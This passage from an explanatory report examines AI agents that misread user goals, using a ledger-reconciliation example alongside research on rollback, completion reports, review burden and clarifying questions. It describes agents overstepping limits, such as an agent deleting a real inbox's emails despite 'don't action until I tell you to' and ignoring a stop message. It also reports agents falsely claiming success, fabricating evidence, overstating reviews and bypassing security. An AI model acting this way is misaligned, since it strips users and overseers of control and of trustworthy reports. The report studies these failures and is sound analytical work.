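An agent that accepts the new goal may still leave the results of the old one in place. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from failures, classifies the effects of tool calls as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. The ledger agent's change from £960 to £690 is reversible if the old figure is still on record. A hotel booking may be compensatable, because the traveller can cancel it for a fee. An email is irreversible once someone has read it, although an apology might limit the damage.

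The agent also has to identify what it changed. In one type of failure in *UndoBench*, a change goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent has to check whether the change happened. Identifying the changes is easier for the ledger agent if its four edits are still in its conversation. If the harness has replaced them with a summary such as "corrected four entries", the agent may no longer have the amount of the deleted entry, which was £1,800.

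Research on agents has paid little attention to this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in language-model agents, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works. Those 27 include ways to reverse a stored fact, compensate for a half-finished task and, most rarely, undo an outside effect such as a payment. Agents can sometimes use the version history or backups of the software they work with, so the survey doesn't show how often users can recover their work.

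A correction also has to take effect before the agent does more damage. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts a February 2026 incident involving Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in a real inbox to archive or delete, ending the instruction with "don't action until I tell you to." The workflow had worked properly for weeks on a smaller test inbox, but this time the agent began deleting emails. Yue messaged it from a phone to stop, but this had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

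The instruction apparently dropped out of the model's context when the harness shortened the conversation to fit the larger inbox. When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered the rule, it answered that it did and had broken it. That answer is poor evidence of what went wrong, because Yue's question had just put the rule back into the conversation. Email services often keep deleted messages for a while, so a user may be able to restore them. If the agent had been sending replies instead, every extra minute could have added messages that nobody could take back.

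### Continuing the session or starting again

A user who spots a misreading can correct the agent in the same session or open a new one with a better request. For tasks that only require an answer, the evidence favours starting a new session. In experiments by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 59% on four kinds of task when it received the details one at a time. Adding a final message that restated everything raised this to 77%, and giving the same details together in a new conversation raised it to 91%. The earlier conversation seems to have lowered the model's score even when the user repeated the whole request.

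Newer models may benefit less from a fresh start. When a database user switched tasks, Tack and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75% by restating the full current request at every turn. The model scored 80% when it received the complete request with no earlier conversation.

Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to gather everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. After a misreading, the user should check the result carefully. The ledger agent might write that the owner "wants the two records to agree", which would carry its mistake into the new session. Repeating the original request unchanged is also risky, because a new agent may misread "reconcile" in the same way.

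Starting a new conversation can make matters worse if the agent has already changed something. Suppose the owner opens a new session and asks clearly for a list of the March discrepancies. The new agent compares the altered ledger with the bank statement, finds that they match, and reports no discrepancies. The old session at least held a record of the edits. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested agents in simulated tool environments and everyday applications and found that cleaning the history made things worse when the error remained in the environment. The owner should therefore restore the ledger before starting again, or give the new agent a full list of what the old one changed.

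*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's conversation and its working environment together to an earlier point, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt. With this system, the ledger agent would return to step 3 with the original entries intact and a note that the owner wants a list.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint can help even when there is no damage to undo. In an example from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent tried four times to open a spreadsheet with tools that weren't installed, filling the conversation with failed attempts. The system went back to a checkpoint but kept a note that the available tools could not read the file directly. The agent then extracted the information with basic shell commands.

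Restoring the agent's working environment doesn't reverse what has happened outside it. If the ledger agent had emailed a supplier to say that the second £1,800 invoice was a duplicate, the owner would still have to write to the supplier after restoring every entry.

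## Confident completion reports on the wrong work

The ledger agent ended its run by telling the owner that the March supplier payments reconcile, with a difference of £0.00. The message is consistent with what the agent did, but the owner would probably conclude from it that the two records had never differed.

### How the agent writes its report

The model writes its report from the same conversation it worked from, where its own plan, actions and results take up far more space than the owner's one-line request. It therefore compares the work with the goal in its plan, and the checks it lists are the ones the plan called for.

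The report doesn't say which reading of "reconcile" the agent chose, because the agent never recorded a choice. By the end, it had only four edits and a matching total to summarise. The agent is sincere in the limited sense that its report matches its own record, but the report still misleads the owner.

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 jobs in a fictional company's business software, such as filling orders within a budget. The agent almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. In one task, it had to scrap some water-damaged LED boards. It assumed the boards would be in a fridge, searched for a fridge location that didn't exist, and took the empty result to mean someone had already discarded them. The researchers suggest that agents mistake working code for a finished task because the software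 rejects malformed commands at once but rarely flags a bad business decision. This explanation fits the failures they saw, but they did not test it by varying the feedback.

### Three kinds of report

A misleading report can accurately describe work toward the wrong goal, overstate progress on unfinished work, or rely on fabricated evidence. The table shows what the ledger agent might write in each case.

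| Kind of report | What happened | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate account of wrong-goal work | It changed four entries and the totals matched | "The March supplier payments reconcile, with a difference of £0.00." |
| Overclaim about unfinished work | It compared only half of the payments | "I checked every March payment against the bank statement." |
| Fabricated evidence | The bank statement would not open, so it made up a total | "The bank total is £84,310, which matches the ledger." |

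Anyone with the full record of the run could catch the overclaim or the invented total by comparing the message with the tool results, but they would find nothing wrong with the accurate account this way.

When a request is clear, though, a report on the wrong work often contains a false claim. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked reports from the SWE-chat logs against what the agents had done. One user wanted a card on a web page to display the reason for an error. The agent edited a similar list on the settings page instead, then reported that the reason would appear in the card. Another agent was updating a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review before accepting. The agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to a different branch from the one the pull request used, and wrote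 "Done". Both users had identified the target, so the researchers could show that the claims were false. The ledger owner's request didn't settle what "reconcile" meant, so the ledger agent's report would probably count as faithful.

A short report could state the agent's assumption in its first sentence, so the owner would see the misreading right away: "I took 'reconcile' to mean correcting the ledger to match the bank. I deleted a second £1,800 payment, changed £960 to £690, moved £650 to April and added a missing £380. I haven't checked these against invoices. If you only wanted a list of differences, these are the four, and I can restore the entries."

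Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming completion state what the claim concerns, how it checked the claim, what record supports it and what remains unverified. The ledger agent could supply all of that without mentioning how it had interpreted the request, so the report also needs a separate line stating that interpretation. In their study, Yang and colleagues did not test whether fuller reports change what users accept.

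### How often reports are false

Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 sampled work reports (37%). These claims include wrong counts and unsupported technical explanations, so the 37% is not a rate of misread goals. They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenge. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, sometimes after making real edits and passing real checks.

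Overclaims about unfinished work are common even in recent models. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of files that fitted within their context windows. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Its report on these incomplete reviews then did one of three things:

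- falsely claimed a complete review (52.8%)
- left the gap unmentioned (27.5%)
- admitted the gap (19.6%)

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers made the collections demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. They count a report as an overclaim only if the agent did not do the work it reported, so the ledger agent's message would not count.

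One possible cause is training that rewards reports for looking finished. If a grader can't tell a complete review from one that is only claimed to be complete, admitting a gap can only lower the score. Smyth and colleagues did not test this, but they point out that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs by customer-service agents. The agent ended by claiming success in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Independent checks may therefore reduce such claims, though telecom tasks may differ in other ways. Advani identified these cases from the wording of the last message and the failed outcome, so the count includes both agents that did nothing and agents that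 did the wrong thing and described it correctly.

Fabricated evidence often follows an earlier failure, as in the terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied. Rahman and colleagues found fabricated evidence even in some runs that passed their final check. Reporting rules can reduce false claims after a failure. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a necessary tool had already failed. The models falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses under the baseline instructions, 9.3% when told to be transparent, and 0.8% when they had to follow a structured format for evidence. Such a format would not have prevented the ledger agent's claim, because the agent had genuine evidence for it.

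### Pull requests whose descriptions do not match the code

Coding agents often deliver work as a pull request, whose description serves as the completion report. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Their score combined three signals: whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the agent had changed the kinds of file it mentioned, and whether the wording suited the type of task.

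By this score, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin. The researchers classified 432 partial or serious mismatches by hand. In 45% of these, the description claimed changes the agent had not made, in 22% it left out significant changes, and in 19% it was generic or placeholder text.

Maintainers accepted 28% of the seriously mismatched pull requests and 80% of the rest. The mismatched ones that were accepted took an average of 56 hours to merge, compared with 16 hours for other accepted pull requests. Much of the acceptance gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests and had only 3.4% of those accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are roughly 62% and 83%. Some of the rejected pull requests may have been abandoned drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty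 changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The association between mismatch and rejection held after they adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but it doesn't show that the descriptions caused the rejections.

The 1.7% is so far below the 37% for work reports mainly because the two studies measured different things. The pull-request score can detect that an agent promised tests and added none, but not that a supposed fix doesn't work. It also detected only 55% of the serious mismatches that people found in a validation sample.

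Other research suggests that most descriptions fit the code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports consistently high similarity between the two. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing individual commits, but people were better at summarising a whole pull request. However, an agent can accurately describe a change that nobody wanted, as the ledger agent could have done with its four edits.

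### How well agents predict their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted with actual success on 100 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. After a model had attempted a task, a fresh agent running on the same model read the code and estimated the chance that it was correct. The agent could inspect the project but not run the tests. In other trials, it made its estimate before any work began, or after being told to search the finished code for bugs. Some of the averages below are calculated from reported gaps and may be off by a point.

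| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted from finished code | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates by 12 to 15 points, but the estimates were still far too high. One reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that failed. When told to look for problems, it noticed that another part of the program would drop the new information, and gave the change a 25% chance.

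Lower estimates are more informative only if they fall further for bad code than for good. For GPT-5.2 Codex they fell by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, so the search did not help it tell the two apart. For Gemini they fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and for Claude by 16 and 8. Those differences are promising, but with so few successes they could be due to chance.

Working on a task doesn't reliably improve a model's estimate of its chance of success either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models after every tool call how likely they were to succeed. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell during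 a run, but about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. The fall may have occurred because their prompt asked about signs of confusion.

Some newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on terminal tasks by 13 to 15 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

An agent's claim that it has finished can be even less informative than a percentage. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six text-based agents declared completion in at least 99% of runs, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed.

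Running the same task several times may not produce a correct solution. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran GPT-5 five times on each of 50 programming tasks. It submitted a solution every time, but on 19 tasks all five were wrong. Mehta attributes this to the model repeating the same misreading, because the wrong solutions were far more alike than solutions to unrelated tasks were. This is weak evidence, since any two attempts to fix the same bug are likely to look alike.

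### What a confidence figure can reveal

An agent is well calibrated if the tasks it gives a 90% chance succeed 90% of the time. But "succeed" can mean that the work does what the agent intended, or that it does what the user wanted. Leaving aside wrong readings that happen to satisfy the user,

chance of the right outcome = chance of the right reading × chance that the work is correct for that reading

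Suppose an agent writes 100 programs and gives each a 90% chance of working as the agent intended. If 90 of them do, its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if it also misread 30 of the requests, and misreadings were no more common among the faulty programs, only about 63 users would get what they wanted. Similarly, the ledger agent could be right to be 99% sure that its totals matched. If there was an 80% chance that the owner wanted corrections, the chance of a useful result would be only about 79%.

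The programming studies don't draw this distinction clearly because their tests define success by what the developers wanted. Some of the failures are therefore probably misreadings, and a well-calibrated estimate would allow for them. Models may be worse at this when a request is unclear, as o3's overconfidence on InteractComp suggests.

A user could ask for separate figures for how sure the agent is that the totals match and how sure it is that the owner wanted the ledger changed. The second question raises the possibility of another reading of the task, though the agent might still answer overconfidently and may not change course. When Mehta told agents to state their understanding of a bug before editing any code, success rates barely moved, from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. But nobody was there to read those statements. An owner who read "I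 will correct the ledger to match the bank" before step 4 could have stopped the agent.

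## The work of reviewing what an agent delivers

To find out that the ledger agent did the wrong task, the owner has to recall the intended goal (a list of discrepancies), work out from the edits what goal the agent pursued, and compare the two.

Bugs are usually easier to find than misread goals because the output itself shows the fault. If an agent reconciling a ledger adds up the payments wrongly, anyone with a calculator can catch the mistake without knowing why the owner wanted the ledger reconciled. But work that pursues the wrong goal can look faultless to a reviewer who doesn't know what the user wanted.

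The person who wrote the request knows the goal, but a colleague or project maintainer may have to reconstruct it from the finished work. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) describes code as a poor record of intent. It notes that a developer may reject a design, add constraints and notice misunderstandings along the way, but the final code usually doesn't show why, or which assumptions remain uncertain.

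### Why a reasonable process can mislead a reviewer

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people check a web-browsing agent's work in three studies of 12 participants each. The interface showed the agent's plan, its actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In a food order, the participant believed a log that listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. Participants found the logs long and repetitive, especially when they came back to a task after doing something else. Some also changed their minds during a run about what would count as a correct result.

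The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process had seemed reasonable. This is a particular problem when an agent misreads the goal, because each step can be a sensible way to pursue the wrong goal.

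The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. A clearer display evidently doesn't guarantee a better review, though the sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study had so few participants.

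### Why large changes are harder to review

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in during a run, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. When reviewing finished code, 63% compared it with the requirements. But 55% found large changes hard to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. More than two-thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents write.

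A fluent completion report makes review harder, because it may describe the work accurately but omit the choice that made it wrong. In the survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not review its actions as carefully. Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without a close look. The ledger owner could make the same mistake by approving each edit as it came up and then checking only the final totals.

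Some teams limit the size of the changes they will review. One developer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) described a limit of 500 lines per pull request. Merge records offer some support for small changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which larger changes met more friction in review and were less likely to be accepted, for every agent studied. The analysis doesn't isolate the effect of size, since larger changes often attempt harder tasks.

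### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* introduced MANDATE, a classification of the ways agents depart from users' expectations when doing delegated work. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They drew up categories by reading posts, then used GPT-5.1 to look for missing ones. A classifier using the same model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The table shows how these failures divide among the 23 categories.

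| Group | Share | Categories and their shares |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running without progress 15.4%; wasting resources 9.1%; stopping early 4.5% |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Instruction violation 13.0%; departing from the expected procedure 11.5%; poor planning 1.8%; failing to adapt 0.5% |
| False accounts | 17.3% | Of its actions 10.3%; of its environment 3.2%; of its tools 3.1%; of its sources 0.8% |
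| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Doing more than the task 7.5%; acting without asking 4.2%; bypassing security 1.3%; asking needlessly 1.2%; acting outside its role 0.8%; improper delegation to other agents 0.6% |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Overconfidence 3.6%; agreeing too readily 1.4%; flattery or excessive apology 1.3%; overrating its own work 0.5% |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Exposing information 2.5% |
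| Passing a check without meeting the aim | 1.9% | Passing a check without meeting the aim 1.9% |

No category corresponds exactly to a misread goal, so neither the 13.0% nor the 1.8% is a rate of misread goals. "Instruction violation" covers agents that broke an explicit rule about how to work, such as "ask before editing". Poor planning includes agents that reframe the user's goal, but also agents that make needlessly complicated plans.

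These are shares of complaints, not of tasks. People are more likely to post about something unusual or infuriating, and they can't post about a failure they never noticed. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human annotators found in a validation sample. Most posts in that sample were ones the classifier had already flagged, so it may have missed a larger share in the full collection.

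A survey of 73 experienced users confirmed that Reddit is a poor guide to how common each failure is. Each participant read scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. The ranking of failures by Reddit share barely correlated with the ranking by participants' experience (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). For example, 15 of the 17 participants asked had seen an agent agree too readily, although this made up only 1.4% of the Reddit failures.

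For the same reason, the Reddit figures can't show whether agents ask too little. Complaints about acting without asking outnumbered complaints about needless questions by more than three to one. But participants rated needless questions among the least serious failures, so people may not bother to post about them.

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated the more serious categories as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. They rated both acting without asking and giving a false account of actions as serious and hard to notice. In many cases, participants were imagining a failure they had never experienced. Those who had experienced a failure generally rated it as less serious and easier to notice, but anyone who had experienced it without noticing would have answered that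 they had not.

A failure can also create a lot of work even when the user gives it a low severity rating. One participant had to inspect everything an agent had changed, discard it all and redo a small fix by hand, yet rated the failure only slightly serious and was willing to delegate again.

The group that includes instruction violations fell from 31.4% of reported failures to 20.7% over the 18 months. Models may have become better at following instructions, as the researchers suggest. But complaints about stopping and resources grew as a share of the total over the same period, which would lower this group's share even if the number of complaints in it stayed the same. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues examined, broken instructions became a larger share of breakdowns, so the Reddit trend may not apply to coding work.

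### Why maintainers reject agents' work

Maintainers' decisions are a more direct record of review. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests by five coding agents and could still open 562. No person had engaged meaningfully with 228 of them. Another 142 duplicated existing work, and 99 failed automated checks.

Misdirected work could account for at most 59 of the 562:

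- 24 added a feature that maintainers did not want.
- 19 had an incorrect implementation, a category that includes solving the wrong problem.
- 9 did not follow the reviewer's instructions, or misunderstood them.
- 7 had a description that reflected a misunderstanding of the task.

That is about 10% of the total, or 18% excluding the abandoned pull requests. The true share of misread goals is probably lower, because these categories also include ordinary coding errors and changes that were too big. In some cases, the agent may have built exactly what its user asked for, but the project's maintainers didn't want it.

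*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports an even lower figure for misdirected work, attributing 2.2% of rejections to building the wrong thing. In one case, an agent's performance changes were technically correct but did not address the bottlenecks that mattered.

Low counts like these are hard to interpret because maintainers often give no reason. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, found no explanation for 68% of 654 rejected pull requests, a sample that included some written by people. Of the agents' rejected pull requests, 1.8% were rejected because they added no value or did not suit the project's aims, or about 6% of those with an explanation. Among people's rejected pull requests with an explanation, the share was about 7%, but that was only three pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) could not determine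 the reason for a third of the 353 rejections it examined.

A maintainer may reject work that passes its tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers. That adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

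The maintainers' reasons included poor style, breaking other code, and failing to solve the reported problem. METR puts failures to solve the problem in the same category as buggy solutions, so its results can't be used to work out how often the agents misread the goal. The agents, the newest of which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't revise their work after feedback. METR expects better prompting and feedback would fix many of the problems.

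### Comparing the two goals automatically

Meta has built a review system, ARCTIC, that carries out the same comparison as a human reviewer looking for wrong-goal work. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe how it works:

1. A model infers what the developer wanted from the conversation with the agent, the agent's plans, and related documents. It does not see the code change.
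2. Another model reads the code change and lists what it does, without seeing the conversation or the agent's summary.
3. A third step compares the two and scores the gap from 0 to 100.

Keeping the first two steps separate prevents a fluent summary from influencing the description of the code. The system rated 118 changes on a five-level scale and matched human annotators 64% of the time, and most of its errors were small. It correctly identified 84% of the changes in the worst category.

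Developers who saw the score reduced the gap by 5.8 points more in their next version than those who did not. But they had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful anyway. The result was also only marginally significant on a second statistical test. Maddila and colleagues attribute no defects to the changes that developers used the system to approve themselves. However, developers later reversed 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of ordinary ones.

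The system can also repeat the agent's misreading, because it infers the developer's intent partly from the agent's replies and plans. It might infer from the ledger agent's conversation that the owner wanted the records to match, and then find no gap.

### How much time review takes

In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84% of developers who frequently used generative AI said it had not reduced the time they spent on code review. Some said their colleagues produced work faster but left others to check and correct it.

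METR's trial of early-2025 AI tools, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), used screen recordings to measure review time. Across 44 tasks on which developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. This figure may understate the time lost to failed delegation because it excludes time spent prompting and waiting. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before reverting everything and starting again by hand. Current agents are much more capable and produce larger changes, so the 9% figure is a poor estimate of the share of time developers spend on review today.

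Review took a much larger share of the time in *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. OpenAI had announced that models could do such tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but after including the time spent on review and redoing failed work, GPT-5 made experts only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. Newer models fail less often, but if every review still took 109 minutes, even a perfect model would make the process at most about 3.7 times as fast.

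### When review costs more than doing the task

Delegating saves the user time on average if

time to write the request + time to review + (chance of a misreading × time to put it right) < time to do the task

Suppose a large reconciliation would take the ledger owner three hours and a small one 40 minutes, and the agent has a 20% chance of misreading either request. The invented figures below are in minutes of the owner's time and assume that the owner catches every misreading.

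| | Large ledger | Small ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewing the work | 40 | 30 |
| Putting a misreading right, on average | 0.20 × 90 = 18 | 0.20 × 40 = 8 |
| Total for delegating | 63 | 43 |
| Doing it by hand | 180 | 40 |

Delegating the large ledger saves almost two hours, but delegating the small one takes three minutes longer than doing it by hand. Review is most likely to take longer than the task itself when the task is short, when checking the result means repeating most of the work, or when a misreading would be slow to undo. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% of developers chose to work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task.

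The owner could save 40 minutes on the large ledger by accepting the work unread. If a review would catch 90% of misreadings, skipping it would let through 18 more in every 100 tasks. The review is worth doing if an undetected misreading takes at least about 222 minutes (40 ÷ 0.18) longer to put right than one the owner catches straight away. A wrongly deleted invoice could easily take that much extra time once the supplier starts asking for payment.

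A more reliable agent reduces the need for review, but perhaps by less than the user expects. Lijo models review as a search in which each extra minute gives the reviewer another chance to find an error. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to deal with if the reviewer misses it. The best amount of checking is then about 16 minutes if 20% of the work contains an error, 12 minutes if 10% does, and four minutes if 2% does. Halving the error rate from 20% saves less than four minutes of checking.

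The model assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error. This is optimistic when the agent has misread the goal, because a reviewer who checks only the totals could keep checking them indefinitely without asking whether the owner wanted the ledger changed.

Trusting an agent too much also makes its work seem to need less review than it does. Lijo had an AI reviewer check business briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none at the true rate. The experiment involved no people, but a confident completion report could plausibly have a similar effect on a human reviewer.

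The owner can save time by checking whether the agent did the right task before checking the details. It would take about a minute to see that the agent had changed entries in the ledger. If the owner wanted only a list, they could then skip the other 39 minutes of checking whether each change was correct.

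## Ways to catch a misreading before the work is done

By step 3, the ledger agent had found every discrepancy but had not yet changed anything. The misreading could have been exposed then if the agent had asked a good question, if the owner had properly read a plan, or if the harness had blocked edits to the ledger. Some methods try to make the model ask at the right moment, and others add a check around the model.

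### How much a question can reveal

Entropy measures how uncertain an agent is about what the user means. If the possible readings have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one reading is certain and one bit when two readings are equally likely. If the ledger agent puts an 80% chance on corrections and 20% on a list,

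*H* = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits

The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, weighted by the probability of each answer. If the agent asks "Do you want a list of the differences, or should I correct the ledger?", either reply identifies the task the owner wants, so the entropy falls to zero and the gain is the full 0.72 bits. Asking "Can you provide more details?" may gain almost nothing.

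Many questions fall in between. Suppose the agent asks whether the owner will go through the result with the bookkeeper, and the owner would say yes 90% of the time if they wanted a list and 30% of the time if they wanted corrections. A yes has a 42% chance and would raise the probability of a list from 20% to 43% and the entropy to 0.99 bits. A no would lower the probability to 3% and the entropy to 0.22 bits. The average entropy after the answer is 0.42 × 0.99 + 0.58 × 0.22 = 0.54 bits, so the expected gain is 0.18 bits. A yes would leave the agent less certain than before, but it would still be useful because it would give the agent a reason to ask again before editing anything.

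Information gain doesn't measure how much harm a wrong guess would do. The gain is 0.72 bits whether a wrong guess would give a chart the wrong colour or delete an invoice, so the agent still has to weigh that harm against the trouble of asking the user. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, instead chooses questions by the expected value of the information. It applies this method to the arguments of a tool call, such as a date or a recipient, and separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions.

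Both calculations need a set of possible readings. An agent that considers only one reading has an entropy of zero, so it has no reason to ask for clarification.

### CIGAsk: rewarding replies that help

Without training in how to ask clarifying questions, models often ask about the wrong thing. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) tests agents that build websites while talking to a user. For every model tested, fewer than 40% of clarifying questions identified a hidden requirement.

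CIGAsk, the September 2026 training method that Li and colleagues developed, teaches a model both when to ask and what to ask. Training works like this:

1. The model receives a question about a financial table, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019.
2. It makes five separate attempts. In each one it can reason, ask up to three clarifying questions, and answer.
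3. GPT-4o plays the user. It has the intended meaning, reveals only the detail that the model asked about, and never gives figures.
4. Each attempt gets a score.
5. The training algorithm compares the five scores and makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts.

One part of the score measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one. Another part, the counterfactual reward, measures how much the user's reply helped:

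gain = log P(correct answer, given the conversation) − log P(correct answer, given the conversation without the reply)

Suppose, for illustration, that the correct answer has a probability of 40% without the reply and 90% with it. The gain is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.4) = 0.81, which the method multiplies by 0.3 to give a reward of 0.24. If the reply did not change this probability, the gain would be zero.

In an example from the paper, a model that had only been prompted to ask for clarification requested "more context". The user repeated the question, and the model gave the wrong figure. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant, the user said 2019, and the model answered correctly.

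The last part of the score depends on when the model asks questions. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear query, and gets nothing for not asking about one.

The table shows results on 1,952 queries for a model with 7 billion parameters. The answer score runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Answer score | Asked on ambiguous queries | Asked on clear queries |
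|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt the model to choose | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Fine-tune on example conversations | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the counterfactual reward | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |

The model learned to ask at all mostly because of the reward for when to ask. The counterfactual reward mainly improved the questions. When the model asked something, its answer score was 0.77 with the counterfactual reward and 0.70 without it. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

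A frozen copy of the model calculates the counterfactual reward. When the model being trained scored its own questions instead, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous queries and its answer score fell to 0.61, probably because the standard for a good question shifted as the model changed.

A model trained to ask clarifying questions may ask too often. This one asked for clarification on about a quarter of the clear queries, but that rate varies with the underlying model. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to Google's Gemma-2-9B, it asked on 81% of ambiguous queries and only 3% of clear ones. In every 100 queries, the Gemma version would ask roughly 13 useful questions and three needless ones, compared with 14 and 22 for the first model.

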